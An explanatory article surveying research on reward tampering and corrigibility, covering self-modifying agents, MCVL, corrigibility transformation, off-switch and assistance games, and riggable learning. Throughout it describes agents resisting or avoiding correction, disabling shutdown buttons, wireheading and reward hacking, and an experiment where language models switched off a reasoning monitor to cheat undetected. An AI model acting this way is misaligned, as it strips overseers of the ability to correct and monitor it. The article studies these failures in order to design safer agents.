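In rocks and diamonds, where the initial function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises the diamond, a standard agent gains by flipping the diamond parameter and bringing in all three objects. But under the function the agent held before the flip, the three objects are worth only $2 - 1 = 1$ per step, less than the 2 for the rocks alone, so a current-reward agent does not flip the parameter. For the same reason, a personal assistant of this kind gains nothing by getting its user hooked on games to win higher ratings later, unless its present reward model already favours a user who plays all day.

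This approach is appealing because designers don't have to foresee and block every method of tampering. The protection also doesn't weaken as the agent gets better at planning. A more capable agent will find more ways to make its future reward easy to earn, but under the assumptions set out below, none of them improves its score.

### From proofs to predictions

The idea goes back at least to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The program starts with axioms about its hardware, its initial code, its environment and its utility function, which is typically the total reward it expects over the rest of its life. It searches for a proof that switching to some new code now yields more utility than leaving the code as it is, and switches only if it finds one. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite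 later, so the proof must also show that waiting isn't worthwhile.

A rewrite that installs an easier-to-satisfy utility function has to pass the same test. The machine would need to prove that the new program scores higher under the old utility function, and a program that optimizes for something else usually scores lower.

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so requiring proof makes the machine pass up some real improvements. Schmidhuber replies that humans couldn't do much with such improvements either. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, describe a more awkward problem for agents that must prove things about their own successors. If the agent's reasoning about itself is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve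 obviously bad changes, but if the reasoning is too weak, the agent can't approve even obviously good ones.

Orseau and Ring (2011) studied self-modifying agents that compare expected values. Some of these agents' actions change the program that will choose their later actions. The companion paper by Ring and Orseau, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, adds a "delusion box", which gives the agent control over its own inputs. The box undermined the goals of three of the four kinds of agent they considered, and only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as expected. An agent that keeps the same goal can still falsify the inputs it uses to evaluate that goal.

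### Three agents that can rewrite their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out which designs are safe when an agent can replace its utility function at any step. The agent's utility function plays the role of the implemented reward function. The paper compares three agents that differ in the function they use to score the future and in the policy they expect will choose their later actions.

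| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy expected to act later | Response to a chance to change its goal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will hold then | Either | Seeks an easier goal | Works only to keep itself running |
| Ignorant | The one it holds now | The present policy | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it holds now | The modified policy | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

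Their example is a chess program that submits its moves as text. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that sets the program's utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent uses the command. If it discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$, a constant utility of 1 gives a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 when $\gamma = 0.95$, and no policy can do better. After that, its chess moves no longer affect its utility, and it only has to make sure nobody restores the old function.

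The ignorant agent evaluates the future with its current reward function but predicts that its current policy will stay in control whatever changes it makes to itself. Entering the command and leaving it alone therefore look equally good to it, so it may do either. The realistic agent predicts that it would win fewer games if it were satisfied with any move. Its current reward function rewards winning, so it does not enter the command.

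In the 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it installs also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a new policy that would do worse, by the original function, after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so installing this policy would lower its expected utility. An optimal agent therefore doesn't install it, and the next policy is optimal too. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

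The theorem covers only changes to the goal. A realistic agent might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy concluded in 2013 that wireheading remained unsolved for self-improving agents above a certain capacity, despite widespread optimism. The 2016 theorem solves part of that problem. It measures success by the initial utility function, so it assumes that the designers got that function right.

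### Why one agent resists correction and another does not

In their 2021 analysis, Everitt and colleagues allow the initial reward function to be wrong and let a user correct it. An agent that always follows its latest reward function may then undo its own work, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later pushing them out to make room for diamonds. Such behaviour is time-inconsistent (TI). A TI-considering agent takes into account that a later reward function will guide its later actions, while a TI-ignoring agent does not. The TI-considering agent is the realistic agent under a new name, and the TI-ignoring agent scores the future the same way as the ignorant agent.

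Two actions are enough to show the difference. The agent chooses $A_1$, the user may revise $\Theta_1$ to $\Theta_2$, and the agent then chooses $A_2$, which leads to state $S_3$. A TI-considering agent predicts that its later self will choose the action that is best by $\Theta_2$, which we can write as $a(\Theta_2)$. It scores the result with $\Theta_1$. By definition, no action does better by $\Theta_1$ than the one chosen to maximise it, so

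$$\mathbb{E}[R(S_3;\Theta_1) \mid S_2, a(\Theta_2)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[R(S_3;\Theta_1) \mid S_2, a(\Theta_1)].$$

The two sides are equal if the reward function stays the same. If revising it would lead to an action that scores lower under $\Theta_1$, the agent gains by preventing the revision. The inequality is the same whether the revision comes from a tamperer or from a user correcting a mistake.

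A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would choose $a(\Theta_1)$ at the second step whatever happens to its reward function. This leaves $\Theta_2$ out of its calculation, so the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a revision. When a revision comes, the agent follows the new function.

In rocks and diamonds, a TI-considering agent predicts that it would gather the diamond after meeting the user. Under its current reward function, that is worth −1 per step and gathering the two rocks is worth 2, so it avoids the user, leaves the switches alone and gathers the rocks. A TI-ignoring agent predicts a reward of 2 per step whether or not it meets the user. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it meets them on its way, accepts the correction and gathers the diamond as intended.

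The good result depends partly on the layout of the world. A TI-ignoring agent neither avoids nor seeks correction, so if the user stood in a distant corner, it would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks. It also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents. Because of this indifference, the same scoring rule counted as a defect in 2016, when the initial goal was assumed to be right, and as a safety feature in 2021, when the goal might be wrong.

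Designers may get a TI-considering or TI-ignoring agent without choosing to. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, are naturally TI-considering. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best action by its current estimates, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

### Three assumptions

If three assumptions hold, a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. The first is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The assumption fails if others can inspect the reward function, and the agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. Human teammates often break this assumption, since engineers normally look at a reward model and act on what they find.

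The function must also be uninformative, meaning that it reveals nothing about how the world will develop. Otherwise a TI-considering agent might change its reward function to try to learn something useful from the user's reaction. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption because it plans as if it will never observe its later reward functions.

Finally, the function must be state-based, meaning it rewards states of the world and not the contents of later reward functions. If a designer adds a bonus for every step on which the agent is running the latest version of its reward code, both types of agent could gain by changing the code or forging its version number. Penalties for self-modification also break this assumption. The 2016 theorem shows that a realistic agent doesn't need them, and they could block useful changes.

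### Screening each new experience

For years this approach existed mainly as theory. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned it into an algorithm, MCVL, which works with standard reinforcement learning methods. These methods store each experience (a state, an action, the reward received and the next state) and train on random samples from the store. MCVL treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent's goal and decides whether to store it:

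1. The agent compares the reward it received with the reward its own model predicted. If they are close, it stores the experience without further checks.
2. If they are not, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps. One copy trains on the existing store, and the other also trains on the new experience.
3. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with a frozen copy of its present estimator.
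4. It stores the experience if the policy trained on it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

For a run of $n$ steps, the estimator adds up the rewards predicted by the agent's learned reward model $\hat R$ and uses its value function $\hat Q$ to estimate everything after that:

$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \hat R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n \hat Q(s_n, a_n).$$

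Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$, and $J^*(\pi)$ its expected return under the intended reward. Write $\pi^+$ for the policy trained with the new experience and $\pi^0$ for the one trained without it. Suppose the estimator is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ for both policies. If the agent admits the experience, then $\hat J(\pi^+) \ge \hat J(\pi^0)$, and so

$$J^*(\pi^+) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^+) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^0) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; J^*(\pi^0) - 2\varepsilon.$$

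Admitting an experience therefore lowers the intended return by at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with leaving it out. By the same steps in reverse, the agent never rejects an experience that would have raised the intended return by more than $2\varepsilon$.

The strength of this guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$. With the settings that Opryshko and colleagues used for most gridworlds ($n = 30$ and $\gamma = 0.95$), their bound on $\varepsilon$ is about 15.7 times the largest error of the reward model plus 0.21 times the largest error of the value function. A reward model that is off by 0.05 per step could by itself make $2\varepsilon$ about 1.6. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real gap to be smaller, because the two policies share most of the estimator's errors. But the guarantee covers one experience at a time, so small losses could add up. The agent also can't check that $\varepsilon$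 is small, because $\varepsilon$ measures the distance from the intended reward, which the agent never observes.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten random seeds for each. Reward hacking was possible in every task. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. A robot arm gets a one-time bonus of 50 if it holds its tip in a small region for 15 frames, as if pressing a button. Two running robots get bonuses that imitate sensor faults. The ordinary learners exploited these flaws. On all seven tasks, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained directly on the true reward.

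The researchers also changed parts of the method to see which mattered. When the agent compared its policy before and after a single training step, it did not reliably avoid hacking, because by the time the policy changed, the estimator already favoured the new behaviour. Discarding every experience with a surprising reward kept the agent from learning the best policy, since some surprises are useful.

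The most informative comparison was with an agent that had no screening. It learned a reward model from clean data, froze the model and trained on its predictions. This much simpler method matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so a good initial reward model was often sufficient. Screening made a clear difference in Absent Supervisor, a gridworld in which the agent observes a penalty for a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present. Nine of ten agents without screening did worse there than the worst agent trained on the true reward.

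MCVL also needs clean data, and without any it hacked as much as the ordinary learner. In one gridworld, 300 training steps in a version without the exploit were enough for every seed to avoid hacking. The researchers built such a version of each gridworld. For the robots, they relied on random movement being unlikely to trigger the bonus. The source of clean data is less clear when the reward depends on a person whom the agent may already have influenced.

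The method also has trouble with reward-input tampering. It solved Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes dry plants look watered, only because the researchers gave it a model of the world that tracked the real plants. Training on the three robot tasks took 1.8, 3.0 and 4.2 times as long as with the ordinary learner.

### When the current reward is wrong

MCVL behaves like a TI-considering agent, since it predicts how an experience would change its later behaviour and judges the change by its present values. It should therefore reject corrections too. Suppose its reward model assigns more reward to rocks than to diamonds, and the user starts rewarding diamonds. Training on the new rewards would produce a policy that gathers diamonds, which the frozen estimator scores lower, so the agent would discard the user's feedback. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a bad initial estimator can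 entrench bad preferences.

Supporters of current-reward optimisation raised the main objection to it themselves. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues noted that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to fix a badly specified goal. If the agent learns values by changing its utility function, it will also have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may even stop exploring, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers expected utility.

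*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) extends the objection to well-meaning agents. Other things being equal, an agent that treats its goal as settled gains from making people less likely to override it. A goal that includes human welfare rules out killing the overseers, but the agent can still make an override less likely without hurting anyone, for instance by making itself indispensable. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that is unsure of its goal, or that expects people to correct its mistakes. It also doesn't show that present systems act on this incentive.

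The damage depends on how wrong the entrenched reward is. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider a utility function that is off by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step. An otherwise perfect agent that preserves it forever loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, this is 0.4 out of a possible 20, and the loss doesn't grow with time. Entrenching a slightly wrong reward may therefore be tolerable. But the mistake in rocks and diamonds reverses the sign of both rewards, which is too large an error for the bound to guarantee a small loss.

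Tětek and colleagues find a different weakness in agents that optimise imperfectly. Suppose an agent accepts any action whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Because it discounts the future, it treats a loss of $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$ as no worse than a loss of $\varepsilon$ at the first step. It may therefore accept a self-modification that does great damage later. With the same numbers, the worst-case loss reaches the full 20 by about step 150. This worst case assumes that the agent can modify itself in any way and that nobody can correct it, but it shows that the 2016 theorem doesn't extend to nearly perfect agents.

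### Rebuilding a goal so that it accepts updates

TI-ignoring agents are one reply to the entrenchment objection. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) offers a more recent reply. Its method converts almost any goal into one that gives the agent no reason to resist updates sent through designated channels, such as an official shutdown signal or a new version of the reward function.

Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions in the real world are the same as they would be in a world where the goal survived every update sent through a designated channel. An agent that takes precautions against updates fails this test, because it would drop the precautions if updates couldn't change its goal.

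The construction first gives the agent a free choice, with every action, to refuse or accept any update that arrives. If refusing costs nothing, the agent has no reason to spend time disabling the channel. Let $Q_G(s, a_0)$ be the return that the agent expects under the original goal $G$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and refuses updates. The new goal pays

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1],$$

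where $i = 1$ means that the agent accepts updates, $i = 0$ means that it refuses them, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting. The agent considers only this immediate payment and ignores later ones.

Suppose a robot can walk straight to a target, past a tile that shuts it down 90% of the time, or first detour to a button that disables the shutdown signal. The values below are invented for illustration, with $\delta = 1$.

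| Action | Value under the original goal | Payment under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Walk straight, accept shutdown | 1 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |

Under the original goal, the robot does best by refusing to shut down. If designers forbid refusal, it does best by pressing the button. Under the new goal, it walks straight to the target and accepts shutdown if the signal comes. The reward doesn't depend on whether an update arrives, so the robot gains nothing by preventing or provoking one. The robot also receives the reward when it chooses an action, before the action takes effect, so tampering can't increase it.

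Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until an update arrives. The proof requires that the original goal doesn't include its own survival, and that the same action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent has. Blocking the channel must also make the agent do at least slightly worse at its goal, because otherwise it has no reason to avoid blocking it.

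In the first test, a gridworld agent could meet two shutdown tiles, only one of which was a designated channel. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of cases, which was close to the maximum because the signal came only 90% of the time. No alternative exceeded 10%. One of them, an agent with no option to refuse, disabled the designated signal in 62.5% of runs. In the second test, agents collected fruit and could receive an update that made them avoid unripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted at least 95% of updates, while an ordinary agent refused about 95%. A large bonus for accepting updates worked nearly as well when fruit was plentiful but less well when it was scarce.

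A third test used three language models and 64 coding problems that they could solve only by cheating. The models could also switch off a monitor that watched their reasoning. They switched it off in 73% of cases when Hudson told them to pass the tests without getting caught, but in only 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. This is weak evidence for the theory because the second prompt told the models not to disable the monitor, so the result mainly shows that they followed an instruction.

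The transformation does not improve the goal. Until someone sends a correction, the agent pursues a mistaken goal as competently as before and may do serious harm. It also accepts any update that arrives through the channel. If its ordinary work has changed a teammate's opinions as a side effect, it will accept updates based on those changed opinions.

### Losing the ability to learn from correction

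Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) warn in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that an agent can accept every update and still fail to learn from it. They base this on what they call the utility–learning tension. When an agent can modify its own learning machinery, changes that improve its performance now may reduce its ability to learn later. Besides its reward, such an agent may be able to alter the range of ideas it can represent, how it updates them, and how it approves further changes.

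Their simplest example is an agent that learns from both task reward and human correction, and gradually lowers the weight it gives correction. Suppose each correction closes half the gap between what the agent does and what the person wants, so that ten corrections close 99.9% of it. If the agent cuts the weight so that each correction closes only 1% of the gap, ten corrections close less than 10%. The agent still runs its update procedure and may still do its task well, so an observer could easily miss the change.

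The problem can also arise when the agent's model becomes too flexible for the amount of feedback people can give. The agent may then memorise each correction as an isolated exception and leave its general behaviour unchanged. Wang and colleagues derive this from learning theory, which guarantees generalisation from limited data only if the models the agent can reach through self-modification have bounded capacity.

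Wang and colleagues present the incentive to become less teachable as a hypothesis. Their direct evidence is a small synthetic study, though other researchers have found that neural networks can lose their ability to learn after long training. Wang and colleagues propose checking, after each self-modification, whether a batch of corrections still changes the agent's behaviour. Current-reward optimisation has no such check, so it allows changes that make the agent harder to teach as long as they don't lower the predicted reward. A TI-considering agent may even prefer such changes.

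## Treating feedback as evidence about a reward the agent cannot change

An agent that judges everything by its current reward function has no reason to seek correction, and some versions resist it. A different approach is to give the agent a goal that nobody can change. On this view, what a person wants is a fixed fact that the agent doesn't know, and ratings, corrections and orders are evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. At step $k$ the agent maximises the expected value of

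$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_*),$$

where a current-reward agent would have $\Theta_k$ in place of the intended parameters $\Theta_*$. Because the agent never observes $\Theta_*$, it averages over the values that its evidence leaves open.

This sum contains no learned reward function for the agent to rewrite. The agent could still corrupt the feedback, but that would only make its evidence about the reward less reliable. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner already prefers either a quick tidy, worth 5 per room, or a thorough clean, worth 2. Both preferences are equally likely, and cleaning to the wrong standard is worth nothing. If the robot asks and gets an honest answer, its expected reward is $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3.5$ per room.

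Suppose the robot first shows off a quick tidy, and this persuades 60% of the owners who want a thorough clean to answer "quick", so that 80% of all owners give that answer. After hearing "quick", the robot can be only $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$ sure that the owner wants a quick tidy. A quick tidy is still its best choice, but its expected value is now $0.625 \times 5 = 3.125$. Averaged over both answers, the robot expects $0.8 \times 3.125 + 0.2 \times 2 = 2.9$ per room. A robot that took its reward function from the answer would gain 0.9 from the demonstration, while a direct learner loses 0.6.

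A direct learner therefore has a reason to seek correction, which a TI-ignoring agent lacks. Greater capability should also help, since a more capable agent can better judge which feedback to trust. Everitt and colleagues show that the only instrumental goal a direct learner can have for feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward. This result requires the feedback to be private, uninformative and state-based, the same three assumptions that current-reward optimisation needs for the reward function.

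### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the best-known version of this idea, a two-player game between a person and a robot that defines the problem of aligning a machine's values with a person's. Such games are now usually called assistance games. At the start, a state of the world and a reward parameter $\theta$ are drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees $\theta$. At each step both players act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta)$.

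Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function by watching someone act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that watched someone get their morning coffee and adopted that person's reward function would want coffee for itself. In their cooperative game, the robot's goal is always the person's reward, so it learns to bring them coffee. The ordinary method also assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, so it doesn't account for people who act in order to teach the robot.

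In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. If the person ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person made one of each instead, they would lose only 0.02 on their own items, and the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50.

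In the best pair of policies, the person teaches the robot in this way. They make one paperclip and one staple whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, because the total of $1 + 50$ is then more than both the $92(1-\theta)$ they would get from staples alone and the $92\theta$ from paperclips alone. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions. Robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from ones that collected the most reward. Algorithms produced the demonstrations, so the result shows what good teaching could achieve but not how people teach.

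The game is hard to solve because each player's best policy depends on the other's, but it is easier than most cooperative games with hidden information because the only thing the players don't share is $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that one can find the best pair of policies by solving a single-decision-maker problem in which each hidden state combines a world state with a value of $\theta$. The robot can then act optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$.

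### When uncertainty makes an agent defer

The same four researchers applied the game to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

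Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, because a rational person will stop the action whenever it is harmful. In general, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\},$$

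which here is the smaller of 6 and 4. With a rational person $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both help and harm. The robot then has a reason to keep its off switch working, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good.

This changes when the person makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability $q$, waiting is worth $6 - 10q$, and the robot waits only if $q$ is below 0.4. A robot that is 95% sure of the action expects 9 from acting and $9.5 - 10q$ from waiting, so it acts without waiting if the person errs more than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equally large, the robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot believes itself to be.

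Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general condition for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ its slope, and $C$ the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions track the value of the action. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person intervened at random. Sometimes the robot should not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

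However, the formula implies that deference fades as the robot learns, because $\sigma^2$ shrinks. Designers can't simply keep the robot uncertain, because an agent that is less sure than its evidence warrants chooses worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limitation of the model, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, gather evidence from them and then decide for itself.

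The person must also know everything the robot knows that is relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

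| User's system | Running the old code | Running the new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. The user does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. So even an assistant that shares a perfectly rational user's goal should sometimes act without asking. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. They also cite work by Emmons and others showing that private information can lead an agent in an assistance game to tamper with what the person observes, even though the two share a reward.

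### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Whether an agent can benefit from influencing what it learns depends on how it turns experience into a reward function. Armstrong and colleagues define this step as a learning process $\rho$, which gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$, where $h$ is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The agent doesn't know which environment $\mu$ it is in, and $\xi$ is its prior over environments.

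A process is unriggable if no policy changes the reward function that the agent expects to learn. That is, the average

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. (The full definition requires this from every point in the history onwards, as well as from the start.) If some policy does change the average, the process is riggable.

Uninfluenceable processes satisfy a stronger condition. There must be a rule $\eta$ that links reward functions directly to environments, so that the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

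$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever that parent answers. Following the banker reward function earns 10 and the doctor one earns 1. The child always learns by the same rule, but whether the process is unriggable or uninfluenceable depends on what the child believes about the parents.

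| The parents' answers, as the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is a separate coin flip | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

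If the parents agree, the right career is already settled, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. But if the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

The child's influence is less obvious in the coin-flip case, because asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the child can't push the average in either direction. Consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the banker function is certain, so $\eta$ must assign that function to every environment consistent with her answer, including this one. By the same reasoning, if the child asks the father, $\eta$ must assign the doctor function to this environment. No rule can assign both functions to the same environment,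 so the learned career depends partly on whom the child asks.

An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and its reward function gives it 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps them, the chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps the functions and then plays to lose, which is the opposite of what the designers wanted.

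Armstrong and colleagues prove that, given a large enough set of environments, every unriggable process can be matched with an uninfluenceable one that has the same expected reward functions. In the coin-flip case, however, the match requires strange mixtures, such as one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function when both parents say "banker". These mixtures are mathematically valid but don't plausibly describe the child's real goal, which makes the result less reassuring.

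A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother costs 1 whichever career turns out to be right. Under the banker reward function, the child gets 9 by asking the mother and 10 by asking the father. Under the doctor reward function, the child gets 0 and 1. Asking the mother is therefore worse under both. The child asks her anyway, because her answer would make the banker function the one that counts, and $10 - 1 = 9$ under that function is more than the 1 available under the father's.

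An agent that maximises reward under an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under every goal it might end up with. For any riggable process, Armstrong and colleagues prove that some relabelling of the candidate reward functions makes the best policy accept such a loss. Riggability can therefore lead an agent to waste resources that it would value whatever its final goal, as well as to favour an easy goal.

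### Optimising what the agent would have learned

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent has to maximise whatever reward function someone will put in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write one itself, so the process is riggable. The process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent instead has to maximise the reward function that someone would have put in the envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own reward function, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

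In general, the designers choose a fixed safe policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, that is unlikely to influence anyone. The agent estimates which reward function the original process would have produced had it followed that policy, and then optimises that function in the real world:

$$P(R \mid \eta, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi^{\text{safe}}, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

The agent's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side. They can help the agent discover which environment it is in, but they can't change the reward function that goes with that environment.

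To test this, Armstrong and colleagues built the career example as a four-by-three grid. Money lies directly north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope directly south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The banker function gives a reward of 10 for the money, the doctor function gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each move. Until the agent asks someone, it gives the two functions equal weight. Under the safe policy, the agent walks straight to the mother, so her answer defines the correct career. Armstrong and colleagues trained each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning. The table gives the results for the best policies.

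| What the parents say | Standard agent, by its own count | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother always "banker", father always "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both always "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin flips | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both agents collect the money, but the standard agent first walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, the standard agent avoids asking anyone because the money counts for half of 10 as long as it hasn't asked. It takes the money, which is worth nothing by the doctor standard. In the third, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and gets the wrong career whenever the parents disagree.

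Part of the counterfactual agent's advantage comes from how the experiment defines the correct answer. The mother's answer counts as correct only because the designers chose a safe policy that visits her, and the father's would have counted if they had chosen one that visits him. The second row is stronger evidence because the standard agent fails even when both parents give the same answer.

Both kinds of agent do well in the rocks and diamonds environment, where the initial reward function wrongly favours rocks and a user can correct it. According to Everitt and colleagues, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible, learns that they want diamonds and gathers the diamond. If there were also an unreliable source of feedback, the agent would not update on it. It would also gain nothing by stepping on a parameter tile, since a switch that the agent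 has flipped itself is not evidence of what the user wants. For the counterfactual agent, Everitt and colleagues choose a safe policy that goes to the user and stays there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers the diamond.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Direct learning requires the likelihood $P(D_{t+1} \mid \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$, which is the probability of each piece of feedback $D_{t+1}$ given what the person wants, $\Theta_*$, and what has happened. The agent never observes $\Theta_*$, so it can't learn this likelihood from experience, and designers have to specify it. They usually choose the Boltzmann formula, which doesn't account for feedback that the agent has corrupted. The cleaning robot discounted the answer "quick" only because it knew how many owners its display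 would sway. A robot that assumed all answers were honest would see no benefit in showing off, but if it showed off by accident, it would believe whatever the owner said next.

The claim that corrupted feedback is merely worse evidence holds only if the agent knows how the corruption works or can check the feedback against something else. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) treats cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a borderline case for this kind of checking. It concludes that, in most realistic settings, the method cannot recover the true reward when the agent's senses are corrupted.

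A wrong model can also make the agent dismiss good feedback. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that decides at each step whether to follow a person's order. If its model is right, the robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and when the person makes mistakes, it does better by sometimes disobeying. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best.

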